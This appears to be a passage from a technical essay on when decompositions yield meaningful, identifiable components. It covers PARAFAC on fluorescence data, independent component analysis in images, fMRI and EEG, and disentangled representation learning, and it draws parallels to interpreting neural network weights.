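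The method can also work when a sample contains substances that the chemist doesn't know about. *Simultaneous determination of aromatic amino acids in different systems using three-way calibration*, a 2014 paper on cell culture and human plasma, reports measuring the same three amino acids despite three unknown substances that also fluoresced. If each unknown substance obeys Beer's law, it adds its own terms and leaves the amino acids' spectra unchanged. Uniqueness makes this possible, and matrix factorisation can't do it without further constraints.

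### How the match fails

If an analyst fits two terms to three amino acids, at least one factor must be a compromise between amino acids. With four terms, the analyst can split one amino acid's term into two copies with the same spectra and divide its concentrations between them in infinitely many ways. In real data, measurement noise will usually favour one split, so the extra factor may look well determined even though it corresponds to no substance.

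Scattered light does not follow Beer's law. Some of the light bounces off the sample with its wavelength unchanged, producing a bright diagonal ridge where excitation and emission wavelengths are equal. In the amino-acid data the two ranges share 51 wavelengths, so a perfectly sharp ridge alone would need 51 rank-one terms. Murphy and colleagues recommend cutting such ridges out or filling them in from neighbouring measurements. According to RDocumentation, one version of the 27-sample data excludes noisy wavelengths and replaces the worst scattering with interpolated values, which together with coarser sampling reduces the tensor from 27 × 233 × 24 to 27 × 116 × 18.

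A sample can also absorb some of the light entering or leaving it. If a container's total absorbance is A, light that crosses half of it keeps 10^(−A/2) of its strength, or about 32% when A is 1. The loss depends on the wavelength and on everything in the sample, so a substance's apparent spectrum changes from one sample to the next. Murphy and colleagues report that more than 97% of 554 Swedish lakes needed correcting for this effect at 250 nanometres. The usual correction requires a separate measurement of how much light the sample absorbs at each wavelength, which the fluorescence tensor doesn't contain.

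Sometimes the fitting procedure produces two enormous factors that almost cancel. For two vectors a and b that are not proportional, consider the sum

t(a + b/t)⊗(a + b/t)⊗(a + b/t) − t(a⊗a⊗a).

As t grows, this two-term sum approaches a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a, which has rank three. The fit keeps improving while the two terms grow without limit, so there is no best pair of terms to interpret. Bro, Engelsen and Nørgaard (2012) call this two-factor degeneracy and note that Tucker models avoid it but are harder to interpret. In fluorescence, one of the two terms would represent a negative amount of light. Chemists can rule this out by requiring concentrations and spectra to be non-negative, since non-negative terms cannot cancel.

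### The checks chemists added

Core consistency, which Bro and Henk Kiers proposed in 2003, tests whether the data fit the CP form. The analyst first fits a CP decomposition with R terms. Keeping its vectors fixed, the analyst then fits the more flexible Tucker decomposition, whose core array G lets vectors from different terms combine. If the CP form is right, G should be close to the array S, which has a 1 wherever all three vectors come from the same term and a 0 everywhere else. The score, as Helwig, in *corcondia*, gives it, is

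100 × (1 − Σ(G − S)²/R).

A perfect match has a core consistency of 100. With two terms, a single stray entry of 1 in the core lowers the score to 50, and larger stray entries can make it negative. The TLViz software guide *Core consistency* demonstrates the measure on Bro's amino-acid data, starting with a four-term model, which has one more term than there are substances.

Under IUPAC's *core consistency diagnostic*, a PARAFAC model is appropriate if its components mainly reflect variation of the CP form, and the score measures only this. The questionnaire scores 100 because its two terms fit exactly and their vectors are linearly independent, even though neither term corresponds to hostility or anxiety.

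Core consistency may also lead analysts to reject useful models. Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan (2023), in *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?*, question its use on food and drink, which can contain many fluorescent compounds. According to Spectroscopy's *New study challenges diagnostic tool for fluorescence analysis of complex samples*, they recommend examining whether the spectra make chemical sense. This is sensible, but if an analyst chooses the number of terms because the factors look meaningful, that is no longer independent evidence that the decomposition found real substances.

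Split-half analysis tests whether the factors depend on the particular samples. The analyst divides the samples into two groups, decomposes each group separately and compares the excitation and emission spectra. The concentrations may differ, but a substance should have the same spectra in both halves. Micó's tutorial for EEMlab, a program for analysing fluorescence data, includes the procedure under model validation. Split-half analysis would probably expose the questionnaire's false factors, since two other people with different histories would generally give different weights on hostility and anxiety.

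Both halves of a dataset can yield the same wrong factors. Harshman makes this point against psychologists who treated finding a factor repeatedly as proof that it was real. If a method distorts the true factors in the same way every time, the distorted factors will be just as stable as the true ones would have been. In fluorescence data, strongly absorbing samples could cause such a distortion if both halves contain similar amounts of them.

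Comparing factors with known substances is the most direct check, because it uses measurements that played no part in the decomposition. It is also the hardest check to apply where chemists use the method most. Murphy and colleagues counted 238 studies from 2011 and 2012 that applied PARAFAC to real data. More than 70% concerned fluorescence, and more than 70% of the fluorescence studies concerned natural organic matter, such as the dissolved remains of plants. Researchers often don't know beforehand how many fluorescent substances an environmental sample contains, what they are or how they behave. The success with amino acids supports using PARAFAC on these samples, but researchers can't identify each factor from that result.

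### What would take the place of Beer's law for weights?

Chemists have reasons independent of tensor decomposition to believe Beer's law. The law implies that each substance contributes one term, and uniqueness then rules out every other set of spectra. Without the law, the decomposition of the amino-acid data would still return three pairs of curves, but we would have no reason to think that each pair belonged to one substance.

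A real mixture has the CP form only approximately, and the amino-acid data could have failed to fit three terms. The weights of a bilinear layer have the form exactly, because the layer's design gives each hidden neuron one term whatever the network has learned. Their fit therefore provides no evidence about concepts.

An equivalent of Beer's law for neural networks would have to connect concepts to terms, for example by stating that each concept the network learns adds one rank-one term to the weights. The neuron that computes (x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) fits the CP form perfectly but violates this law, because it does one job for recipes and another for programs. A chemist faces a similar problem when two substances always occur in the same ratio, but can solve it by preparing samples with different ratios. An analyst who has only the weights can't use this solution, because a weight tensor has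 no index for samples.

Networks whose concepts researchers know in advance could provide the same kind of evidence as laboratory-made mixtures do in chemistry. The MNIST challenge with a hidden picture was a small test of this kind, but for eigenvectors rather than CP factors. If many such tests supported a law, researchers would also need to specify where it stops holding. Chemists can measure a sample's absorbance to check whether it is too concentrated for Beer's law, but analysts have no comparable measurement for checking whether a neuron's term represents one concept or several.

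## What did independent component analysis show about unique components?

Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on the statistical assumption that the sources behind the data vary independently of each other, whereas chemists who use the CP decomposition rely on a law about how light behaves. The standard example is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA tries to recover the voices without knowing the weights. ICA is closely related to the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, note that a probabilistic form of dictionary learning differs from ICA only in allowing noise and more components than measurements.

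### Why independence fixes the axes

The model is x = As, where x is the vector of measurements at one moment, s is the vector of sources, and column r of the mixing matrix A holds the weight of source r at each sensor. The analyst has many samples of x but doesn't know A or s. In 1994 Pierre Comon showed that the distribution of x determines A, up to the order and scale of its columns, if A is invertible, the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian (follows the bell curve). His result builds on one that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. Comon's result doesn't extend to arbitrary nonlinear mixtures.

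Independence is a much stronger condition than a lack of correlation. A linear transformation called whitening can always make the variables uncorrelated and give each a variance of 1. But whitened data stay white when rotated, so after whitening the components can still be rotated, much as matrix factors can.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that independence removes this freedom. Suppose two analysts find different sets of independent sources in the same data, s and s′ = Ms, all with a variance of 1. M must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Because the sources in s are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability density is a sum of one function per source, and its second derivatives form a diagonal matrix D. The second derivatives with respect to s′ form the matrix MDMᵀ, which must also be diagonal because the sources in s′ are independent too. If the entries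 of D all differ, M can only reorder the sources and flip their signs, by the same eigenvector argument that fixed the two viewers' tastes in the ratings tables.

For a Gaussian source, the second derivative is the same everywhere, so two Gaussian sources with equal variance always have equal entries in D, and M can rotate them freely. For any other source with a smooth density, the second derivative varies, and there is a point where all the entries differ.

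A joystick gives a case small enough to work in full. It moves inside a square opening, so its left–right position s₁ and its forward–back position s₂ are independent. Each takes every value between −√3 and √3 equally often, which gives it a variance of 1. Two sensors record different mixtures of the positions. After whitening, only an angle θ remains unknown, and the candidate source at that angle is

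y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ.

The analyst can find θ from the excess kurtosis of y, which is E[y⁴] − 3 for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for most sharply peaked distributions with heavy tails, and negative for flat ones. Each joystick position has an excess kurtosis of 9/5 − 3 = −1.2, and for a sum of independent variables the contributions add up with the fourth powers of the weights:

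excess kurtosis of y = −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The kurtosis is −1.2 on the true axes and −0.6 at 45 degrees, so changing θ until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible recovers the two positions. If both positions were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be zero at every angle. If only s₂ were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be −1.2cos⁴θ, which is still farthest from zero along s₁, and s₂ would be the direction at right angles to it. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the general principle with the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are the sources.

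### The cumulant tensor

The kurtosis in every direction comes from one tensor with four indices. For measurements with mean zero, the fourth-order cumulant tensor C has the entries

Cᵢⱼₖₗ = E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxⱼ]E[xₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxₖ]E[xⱼxₗ] − E[xᵢxₗ]E[xⱼxₖ].

For independent sources with a variance of 1, the corresponding tensor is zero except where all four indices are the same, and there it equals the source's excess kurtosis κᵣ. Substituting x = As gives

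C = κ₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + … + κₙ aₙ⊗aₙ⊗aₙ⊗aₙ,

where aᵣ is column r of A. This is a CP decomposition with one term for each source whose kurtosis is not zero. The covariance matrix has a similar form, a₁⊗a₁ + … + aₙ⊗aₙ, but with only two indices it leaves the rotation open. A source with zero kurtosis drops out of C even if it is not Gaussian, so an algorithm that uses only kurtosis can fail where Comon's theorem still applies.

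The cumulant tensor has the CP form, with no more terms than there are sources, because the sources are independent, whereas a bilinear layer's weights have that form by design. Dependent sources will usually add other terms to the tensor, so a failure of independence can show up in the data.

### Stable answers from dependent sources

When the original sources are not independent, independent component analysis (ICA) can return different components, with no sign in its output that the independence assumption failed. Suppose a joystick moves inside a diamond-shaped opening and visits every point in it equally often. Its left–right position, s₁, and forward–back position, s₂, are uncorrelated but not independent, because pushing the stick fully to the left forces it to the middle of its forward–back range. The diagonal coordinates, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, are independent and uniform,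 so ICA will return them instead of s₁ and s₂.

| Positions of the stick | Excess kurtosis along each true axis | Excess kurtosis along the diagonals | What ICA returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a square | −1.2 | −0.6 | The true axes |
| Uniform in a diamond | −0.6 | −1.2 | The diagonals |
| Uniform in a circle | −1 | −1 | An arbitrary pair of axes |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | An arbitrary pair of axes |

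If the stick has one motor for each true axis, the diagonals are the wrong generating factors, yet they pass every statistical test. They are exactly independent and unique, and more data would only make their estimates more precise. The theorem applies to them because the data are a mixture of two independent variables. But those variables are not the ones the motors control, and the analyst would have to know about the motors to discover this.

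Independent component analysis fails on the circular opening for a different reason. The positions are not Gaussian, but no two directions are independent and every direction has the same kurtosis. An algorithm will still find a best angle and report two components, because a real sample will be slightly lopsided.

Many ICA algorithms start from random values and can stop at different solutions, so rerunning the analysis can show which components are stable. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* lists convergence to local optima among ICA's practical problems. In 2004 Johan Himberg and colleagues introduced Icasso, which runs ICA many times, from different starting points or on resampled data, and clusters similar components from different runs. The quality index of each cluster is the average similarity of components inside it minus their average similarity to components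 outside it. A component that returns almost unchanged in every run scores close to 1. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* (2022) reports that the popular algorithms Infomax and FastICA can give different results on the same brain scans, and that ten runs of Infomax combined with Icasso gave consistent components.

Icasso would probably expose the circular opening if the analyst resampled the data, because the best angle would change with each resample. Changing only the starting points might not expose it, since every run could find the same accidental optimum. The diamond's diagonals would score close to 1 with either method. A high score therefore shows that the algorithm and the sample determine a component, not that the component is one of the sources.

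### Edges in natural images

ICA's most famous result comes from data with no known sources to compare the components with. In *The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) applied an ICA algorithm to photographs of natural scenes. Each component was a filter that responds to an edge at a particular place and angle. These filters resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges. Bell and Sejnowski also found that the ICA filters gave sparser outputs than principal components and another whitening method. Sparse outputs are near zero most of the time and occasionally large.

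The result fitted Horace Barlow's earlier theory about the purpose of edge detectors. Neighbouring pixels are highly redundant, and Barlow suggested that the visual system recodes them into less redundant signals. If edge filters are the independent components of natural scenes, they would be the ideal linear code for reducing this redundancy.

To measure how much redundancy ICA removes, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, compared it with whitening followed by a random rotation, which removes correlations but does not favour edges. This is a good null model because it isolates the part of the result that depends on the choice of axes. They measured redundancy as the total statistical dependence between filter outputs, which is zero when the outputs are independent. The data were about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels from the same colour photographs on which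 an earlier group had reported an advantage of more than 100% for ICA over principal components.

| | Colour images | Grey images |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction from random whitening, relative to raw pixels (bits per component) | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Further reduction from ICA (bits per component) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| ICA's further reduction as a share of its total | 3.20% | 2.39% |

Principal components gave about half of ICA's small further reduction. ICA's advantage was similar for larger patches, at around 3%. In Bethge's earlier study of grey images, published in 2006, the difference between ICA and other whitening methods was always below 5%. Eichhorn and colleagues could not explain the other group's much larger figure because it was unclear how that group had made its estimates. They published their own code and data.

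Two further tests rule out the possibility that the reduction was small only because little dependence was left to remove. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its distance from the average patch. Rotating the axes makes no difference to this model, so it can't favour edges. It fitted better than ICA, even though it has two adjustable numbers and the ICA model for colour patches has more than 10,000. Compared with random whitening, it improved the fit by 0.28 bits per component on colour images and 0.29 on grey ones, while ICA improved it by 0.16 and 0.09.

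In the other test, Eichhorn and colleagues checked for dependence directly. They shuffled each component's values among the patches, separately from the others, which would not change the overall statistics if the edge components were independent. Along random directions, the shuffled data were almost Gaussian, as sums of many independent numbers should be, but the real data were sharply peaked. The edge components therefore cannot be independent. High-contrast patches, for example, tend to have large values on many components at once.

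Comon's theorem doesn't explain the edge filters, because natural images violate its main premise. The algorithm did return interpretable components, and they resemble simple cells in the brain, though *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* notes that Dario Ringach found important differences between ICA components and the simple cells of macaques. The components' interpretability and their resemblance to simple cells are separate pieces of evidence, and neither follows from the components being unique or nearly independent.

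Eichhorn and colleagues consider the objection that 3% of the redundancy could matter a great deal, since the subtler statistics of an image can carry much of its content. They found no sign that the part ICA captures is that important. Artificial patches generated from the ICA model looked no more natural to them than patches from the random one, and principal components reconstructed an image more accurately from the same amount of information. The reconstruction test favours principal components partly because they are perpendicular, which has little to do with whether edges are meaningful. The size of a statistical gain is also a poor guide to meaning in general, as experiments on brain signals show.

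### Independence or sparsity in brain scans?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes called voxels. Researchers usually model a scan as a sum of maps, each multiplied by its own time course, and use ICA to find maps that are independent across voxels. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, pointed out that there is no physical reason for the brain's maps to be independent in this sense.

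Daubechies and colleagues reanalysed scans of people looking at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses, shoes and random patterns. The original study had shown that each category produces a distinct pattern in part of the visual cortex, though the patterns overlap heavily. On the original scans, both Infomax and FastICA found one component that tracked when pictures of any kind appeared, and none that tracked a single category. The researchers then spliced together the periods in which people viewed the same category. Using components from the spliced scans, they identified the category in a separate set of scans with 89% accuracy for Infomax and 82% for FastICA, compared with 96% for the original study's method. ICA had thus captured real detail even though the independence assumption was "surely violated", but only after the researchers had sorted the data by category.

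Daubechies and colleagues attributed ICA's success to sparsity. If two maps are each either on or off in every voxel, they are independent when the share of voxels where both are on equals the product of their separate shares. Two maps that each cover 5% of the brain should therefore overlap in 0.25% of it, so they are nearly independent even if they don't overlap at all. Two maps that each cover 40% should overlap in 16%, so they are far from independent if they don't overlap. Because small, separate regions are automatically almost independent, it is hard to tell whether an algorithm responds to sparsity or independence.

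To separate the effects of independence and sparsity, Daubechies and colleagues simulated two images, each with a box of high activity on a quieter background, and mixed them. Moving and resizing the boxes changed the images' sparsity and their dependence on each other. Infomax and FastICA recovered the original images when the boxes were small, even if the images were somewhat dependent, but failed with some larger boxes even when the images were independent. The researchers concluded that the algorithms select for sparsity.

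Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that resizing a box also changes the distribution of values in the image. In the cases that failed, the values had two peaks and a kurtosis near zero. The standard versions of Infomax and FastICA are designed for values with a single peak and heavy tails, so they should fail on such images whether or not sparsity matters. They repeated the experiment with sources that were independent by construction, a new random mixing matrix for each of 100 simulations, and four algorithms. The table gives the separation error, which runs from 0 to 1. Calhoun and colleagues counted anything below 0.1 as good.

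| Size of the active box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax for peaked sources | Infomax for flat sources | ICA-EBM, which adapts to the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

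The adaptable algorithm succeeded every time, including on large boxes, whose kurtosis is almost zero and so gives almost no information. The theorem still covers these sources because they are far from Gaussian in other ways. FastICA and the standard Infomax did best on very large boxes, which are the least sparse by the definition Daubechies and colleagues used.

This is good evidence that the original failures came from a mismatch between the algorithms and the sources, but weaker evidence that sparsity played no role. When the active box fills nearly the whole image, the background is only a small patch, so the image is sparse if we measure from the active level instead of the background level. Calhoun and colleagues themselves show that the amount of sparsity depends on where we put zero.

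The reply also doesn't establish that real brain maps are independent. An algorithm that maximizes independence returns the most independent components it can find, even when no set of components is fully independent, as in natural images. Calhoun and colleagues simulated independent sources, which was the right way to test the algorithms, but their results can't show whether the brain has such sources. They accept that ICA can separate some sources that are not strictly independent, which they describe as already well known. The theorem gives no guarantee in those cases, so researchers need some other reason to trust the maps.

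### A physical test for EEG components

Physics gives researchers some idea of what a source should look like in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record voltages from many parts of the brain at once. Tissue conducts these voltages almost instantly, and they add up at each electrode, so the linear model x = As is physically reasonable. Anatomy also gives some support for assuming that the sources are independent. Nearby neurons in the cortex have far more connections with each other than with distant ones, so activity should synchronise more within small patches than between them.

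A small patch of cortex acting in synchrony produces nearly the same voltage pattern on the scalp as a single current dipole, a tiny source with a positive and a negative end. In *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012) tested components against this pattern. Each component has a scalp map, the column of A that gives its strength at every electrode. They counted a map as near-dipolar if the best-fitting single dipole explained more than 90% of its variance. The algorithms used only the voltages, not the electrode positions, so their objectives did not reward dipolar maps.

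The data came from 13 people doing a memory task, with 71 channels and about 300,000 time points for each person. Delorme and colleagues ran 22 algorithms and measured how much statistical dependence each one removed. These are some of the results:

| Algorithm | Dependence removed (kilobits per second) | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Extended Infomax | 43.02 | 43.8% |
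| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Principal components | 41.86 | 4.4% |

Principal components are usually unique too, yet only about 3 in 71 had near-dipolar scalp maps, and most of those came from eye movements. Principal components must have scalp maps that are perpendicular to each other, so the later maps look like checkerboards, which no single source would produce. AMICA, which fits a flexible distribution to each source, found about 34 near-dipolar components in 71. Uniqueness can't explain this difference, since both methods have it. Separate patches of cortex are better described as independent than as having perpendicular scalp maps.

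AMICA removed only 3% more dependence than principal components did, about the same margin as in natural images, but it found eleven times as many near-dipolar maps. A small statistical gain can therefore come with a large gain in physical meaning. Edge filters may likewise be important even though they remove so little redundancy, but the evidence that images are not made of independent edges still stands.

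Across 18 algorithms, the relationship between the two measures was close to a straight line. With a stricter limit of 5% unexplained variance, the dependence removed accounted for 96% of the differences in the share of near-dipolar maps. The trend was positive in 12 of the 13 people. But the 96% figure leaves out four algorithms, three of which did not fit the pattern. ERICA removed the least dependence of all 22, yet 39.7% of its components were near-dipolar, a larger share than FastICA's. Delorme and colleagues suggest that the default settings of these three algorithms may not have suited such large recordings. That is plausible, but leaving them out makes the 96% weaker evidence for the relationship.

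The fourth omission shows how the dipole test can give misleading results. Sphering, a method that whitens the data while keeping each component centred on one electrode, scored 87%, far more than any ICA algorithm. It scored so high because a map with a single peak under an electrode always resembles the map of a dipole just below it. These dipoles reflect the positions of the electrodes, not the sources in the brain. A physical criterion like this one is therefore informative only for methods that don't satisfy it automatically.

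The absolute percentages also need some caution. Delorme and colleagues chose 14 of their 23 volunteers partly by how good the ICA results looked, taking seven with many dipole-like maps and seven with fewer, and later dropped one for whom every algorithm failed. This affects the overall rates more than the ranking of the algorithms. Even with AMICA, about half of the components had no good dipole fit. Some of these failures may come from the simplified spherical model of the head, or from sources that involve two patches at once. Many of the components that did fit came from eyes, muscles or loose electrodes. Delorme and colleagues also had no recordings from inside the volunteers' heads, so they could show that a map looked as if it came from one compact source but couldn't check that the source was there.

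## What did disentangled representation learning show about identifiable factors?

Researchers who study disentangled representations mostly train networks on pictures from simulators, so they know the factors that generated the data, unlike researchers who work with photographs or brain recordings. One standard collection, dSprites, shows a single white shape on a black background and varies properties such as its kind, size and position. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate depends on at most one such factor, so moving the shape sideways changes only one coordinate. Researchers hoped that a network could learn such a representation from the pictures without labels for the factors. But a simulator turns its factors into pixels through a nonlinear function, so the theorem behind linear ICA doesn't apply.

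### Codes that look the same after mixing

The usual tool was the variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder network turns each picture into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder network turns the code back into a picture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

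Suppose the code has two coordinates, z₁ for a dot's horizontal position and z₂ for its vertical position. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The rotated coordinates

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are therefore independent standard Gaussians too. As Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out, the decoder can undo the rotation as its first step and produce exactly the same distribution of pictures. Both of the new coordinates change when the dot moves sideways, but no number of pictures could show which code is the right one.

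Non-Gaussian sources remove this problem for linear mixtures but not for nonlinear ones. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed the nonlinear result in 1999, generalising a construction that Darmois gave in 1952. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, the analyst can choose almost any function of the data as the first component, then define the second as a point's rank among points with the same value of the first. This rank has the same distribution for every value of the first component, so the two are independent.

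The joystick in a square opening shows how this works. Let its positions s₁ and s₂ run from 0 to 1, and start from their sum, t = s₁ + s₂. Among all positions with the same t, s₁ takes each of its possible values equally often. Let u be the place of s₁ within that range, as a fraction, and let v be the share of all positions that have a smaller sum than t. When t is at most 1,

v = t²/2 and u = s₁/t.

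Like s₁ and s₂, u and v are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but each depends on both s₁ and s₂. When s₁ is 0.2 and s₂ is 0.6, u is 0.25 and v is 0.32. If only s₁ changes, to 0.4, u rises to 0.4 and v to 0.5. Linear ICA would never return this pair, because u and v are not linear mixtures of s₁ and s₂. But an analyst who allows any smooth mixture has no statistical reason to reject it. Starting from 2s₁ + s₂ would give yet another pair.

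Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions that leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every original factor. A simulator driven by the original factors and one driven by the new coordinates can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method trained only on the pictures can't distinguish the two simulators, so any representation it learns is entangled for at least one of them.

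The theorem rules out a method that works for every simulator. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a method could exploit. They conclude that success requires assumptions about both the method and the data, because a method that always selects one particular code is useful only if the data were produced in a way that matches that code.

### Twelve thousand models

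They also tested the leading methods of the time in practice. They used six variants of the VAE, six strengths of each method's extra training penalty, 50 random seeds and seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 combinations. Four of the data sets were standard collections with known factors, including dSprites. The other three were harder versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. Every model had the same architecture and ten code coordinates. They measured disentanglement with six published metrics, all of which require the true factors.

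On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. The method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a bad setting and a good seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and a bad seed.

A practitioner without labels would also need a way to recognise the lucky runs. Locatello and colleagues compared the metrics with quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, and found no clear pattern. They then tried choosing settings on labelled data and reusing them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the setting with the best score for one seed, metric and data set, and compared it with a randomly chosen model under a different seed. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well. Choosing settings at random would do this about half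 the time.

| Metric used in the comparison | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Randomly chosen metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Labels help a great deal on the data set they came from but only a little on another. Knowing a good setting isn't enough to tell which of its 50 runs turned out well.

We would expect the seed to affect the results if many different codes fit the pictures equally well and the starting point determined which one the model learned. But imperfect training can also make runs differ, even when there is a single best solution, so the seed's effect doesn't prove this explanation. The study also fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

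A method can also meet its objective without producing the intended representation. A VAE's encoder gives an average and a spread for each coordinate, and training uses random draws from that range. Stronger penalties generally made the drawn coordinates less correlated. But researchers normally use the averages as the representation, and for most methods the averages became more correlated as the penalty grew.

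### What each reply assumes

Several later theorems restore identifiability by adding an assumption. They promise structural identifiability, but only if the assumption is true.

Khemakhem and colleagues use an additional observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The factors must be independent given its value, and their distributions must change with it. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 in the morning, and in the afternoon z₁'s variance rises to 4 while z₂'s stays at 1. The rotated coordinates z₁′ and z₂′ are still independent in the morning, but in the afternoon their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent and the rotation is ruled out.

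Whether the factors can be identified depends on how the conditions change. If only the averages of Gaussian factors change between morning and afternoon, the rotated coordinates remain independent at both times, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a linear ambiguity remains. With n factors, each described by k changing parameters, their main theorem requires at least nk + 1 suitably different values of the extra variable, so ten factors whose averages and variances both change would need 21 values. The theorem also requires that the function from factors to data never give the same output for two different sets of factors.

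In a simulation with five factors and 40 time segments, Khemakhem and colleagues' method recovered the factors with an average correlation above 0.95, while three ordinary VAE methods failed. The simulated data were built to satisfy the theorem's main assumptions. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee's training requirements include infinite data, an infinitely flexible model and the best possible value of the training objective. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

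A different reply uses pairs of pictures, such as two nearby frames of a video of a robot arm, in which some joints have moved and others haven't. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) show that such pairs can be enough to identify the factors, even if nobody says which ones changed. When a joystick moves only sideways, only one of its true coordinates changes, but both u and v do. A method that looks for codes in which few coordinates differ between the frames can therefore reject u and v.

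Their theorem assumes independent, continuous factors, a smooth and invertible simulator, unlimited data, and a known and constant number of changes per pair. The changes must also vary enough from pair to pair to isolate each factor. If the arm's elbow and wrist always move together, no pair can separate them. In practice, the method estimates which coordinates a pair shares by finding those whose encodings differ least, and averages each one so that both pictures have the same value. The researchers trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets, one of which contained real images of a robot. They report that the method reliably learned disentangled representations and that they could choose good models without labels. They acknowledge that real data may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

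The remaining replies restrict the function that turns factors into data. Horan and colleagues did this in 2021 by assuming local isometry. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) defines this as equal changes in different factors causing equal changes in the observation, in units that stay fixed throughout, and objects that data-generating processes don't generally have this property. Even a white disc on a black square doesn't have it, because moving a disc with a radius of 5 pixels sideways by one pixel changes about 20 pixels, while moving a disc twice as wide the same distance changes about 40.

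*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) needs a weaker assumption, which the disc does satisfy. The derivatives of the picture with respect to each factor must be perpendicular to one another. Moving the disc to the right adds light on one side and removes it on the other, whereas enlarging it adds light all round, so the pixel-by-pixel products of the two changes sum to zero. The factors don't have to be independent, but every combination of their values must be possible, and a technical condition limits how they may interact.

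The second assumption is necessary because perpendicular effects alone don't determine the factors. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a rectangular field. We can describe its position by two distances along the sides or by a distance and an angle, and in both descriptions the two coordinates move the ball in perpendicular directions. Only the distances along the sides can take every combination of values, because the farthest the ball can be from a given point depends on the angle. If the ball could only roll around a curved strip, such as the bend of a running track, distance and angle could take every combination and the straight coordinates could not. The factors identified would therefore depend on the shape of the field, even if the same two motors moved the ball.

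A programmer may also use factors that violate the first assumption. If the simulator specifies a disc by its left edge and its radius, enlarging the disc also moves its centre to the right. The effects of the two factors are then not perpendicular, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can be recovered. Simon and colleagues would reply that perpendicular effects are part of what makes something a meaningful factor. This is a reasonable way to define "meaningful", but part of the link between identifiable and meaningful factors then comes from the definition.

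In their main experiment, the researchers trained 720 models on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the perpendicularity constraint fitted the data but failed to recover the factors, while constrained models often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were strongly dependent. As in the simulation by Khemakhem and colleagues, the researchers generated the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the results confirm that the method works when those assumptions hold.

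Another experiment helps explain why VAEs had some success. An ordinary VAE gives each picture's code an independent spread along each coordinate, and earlier researchers had proved that this indirectly encourages the coordinates to have perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues replaced the independent spreads with a more flexible distribution and left the rest of the training unchanged. On one common metric, where 1 is perfect, the average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes. The ordinary VAE's scores had therefore depended on the independent spreads, which its designers mostly hadn't intended as an assumption. Scores also varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across ten runs of the ordinary VAE on 3DShapes.

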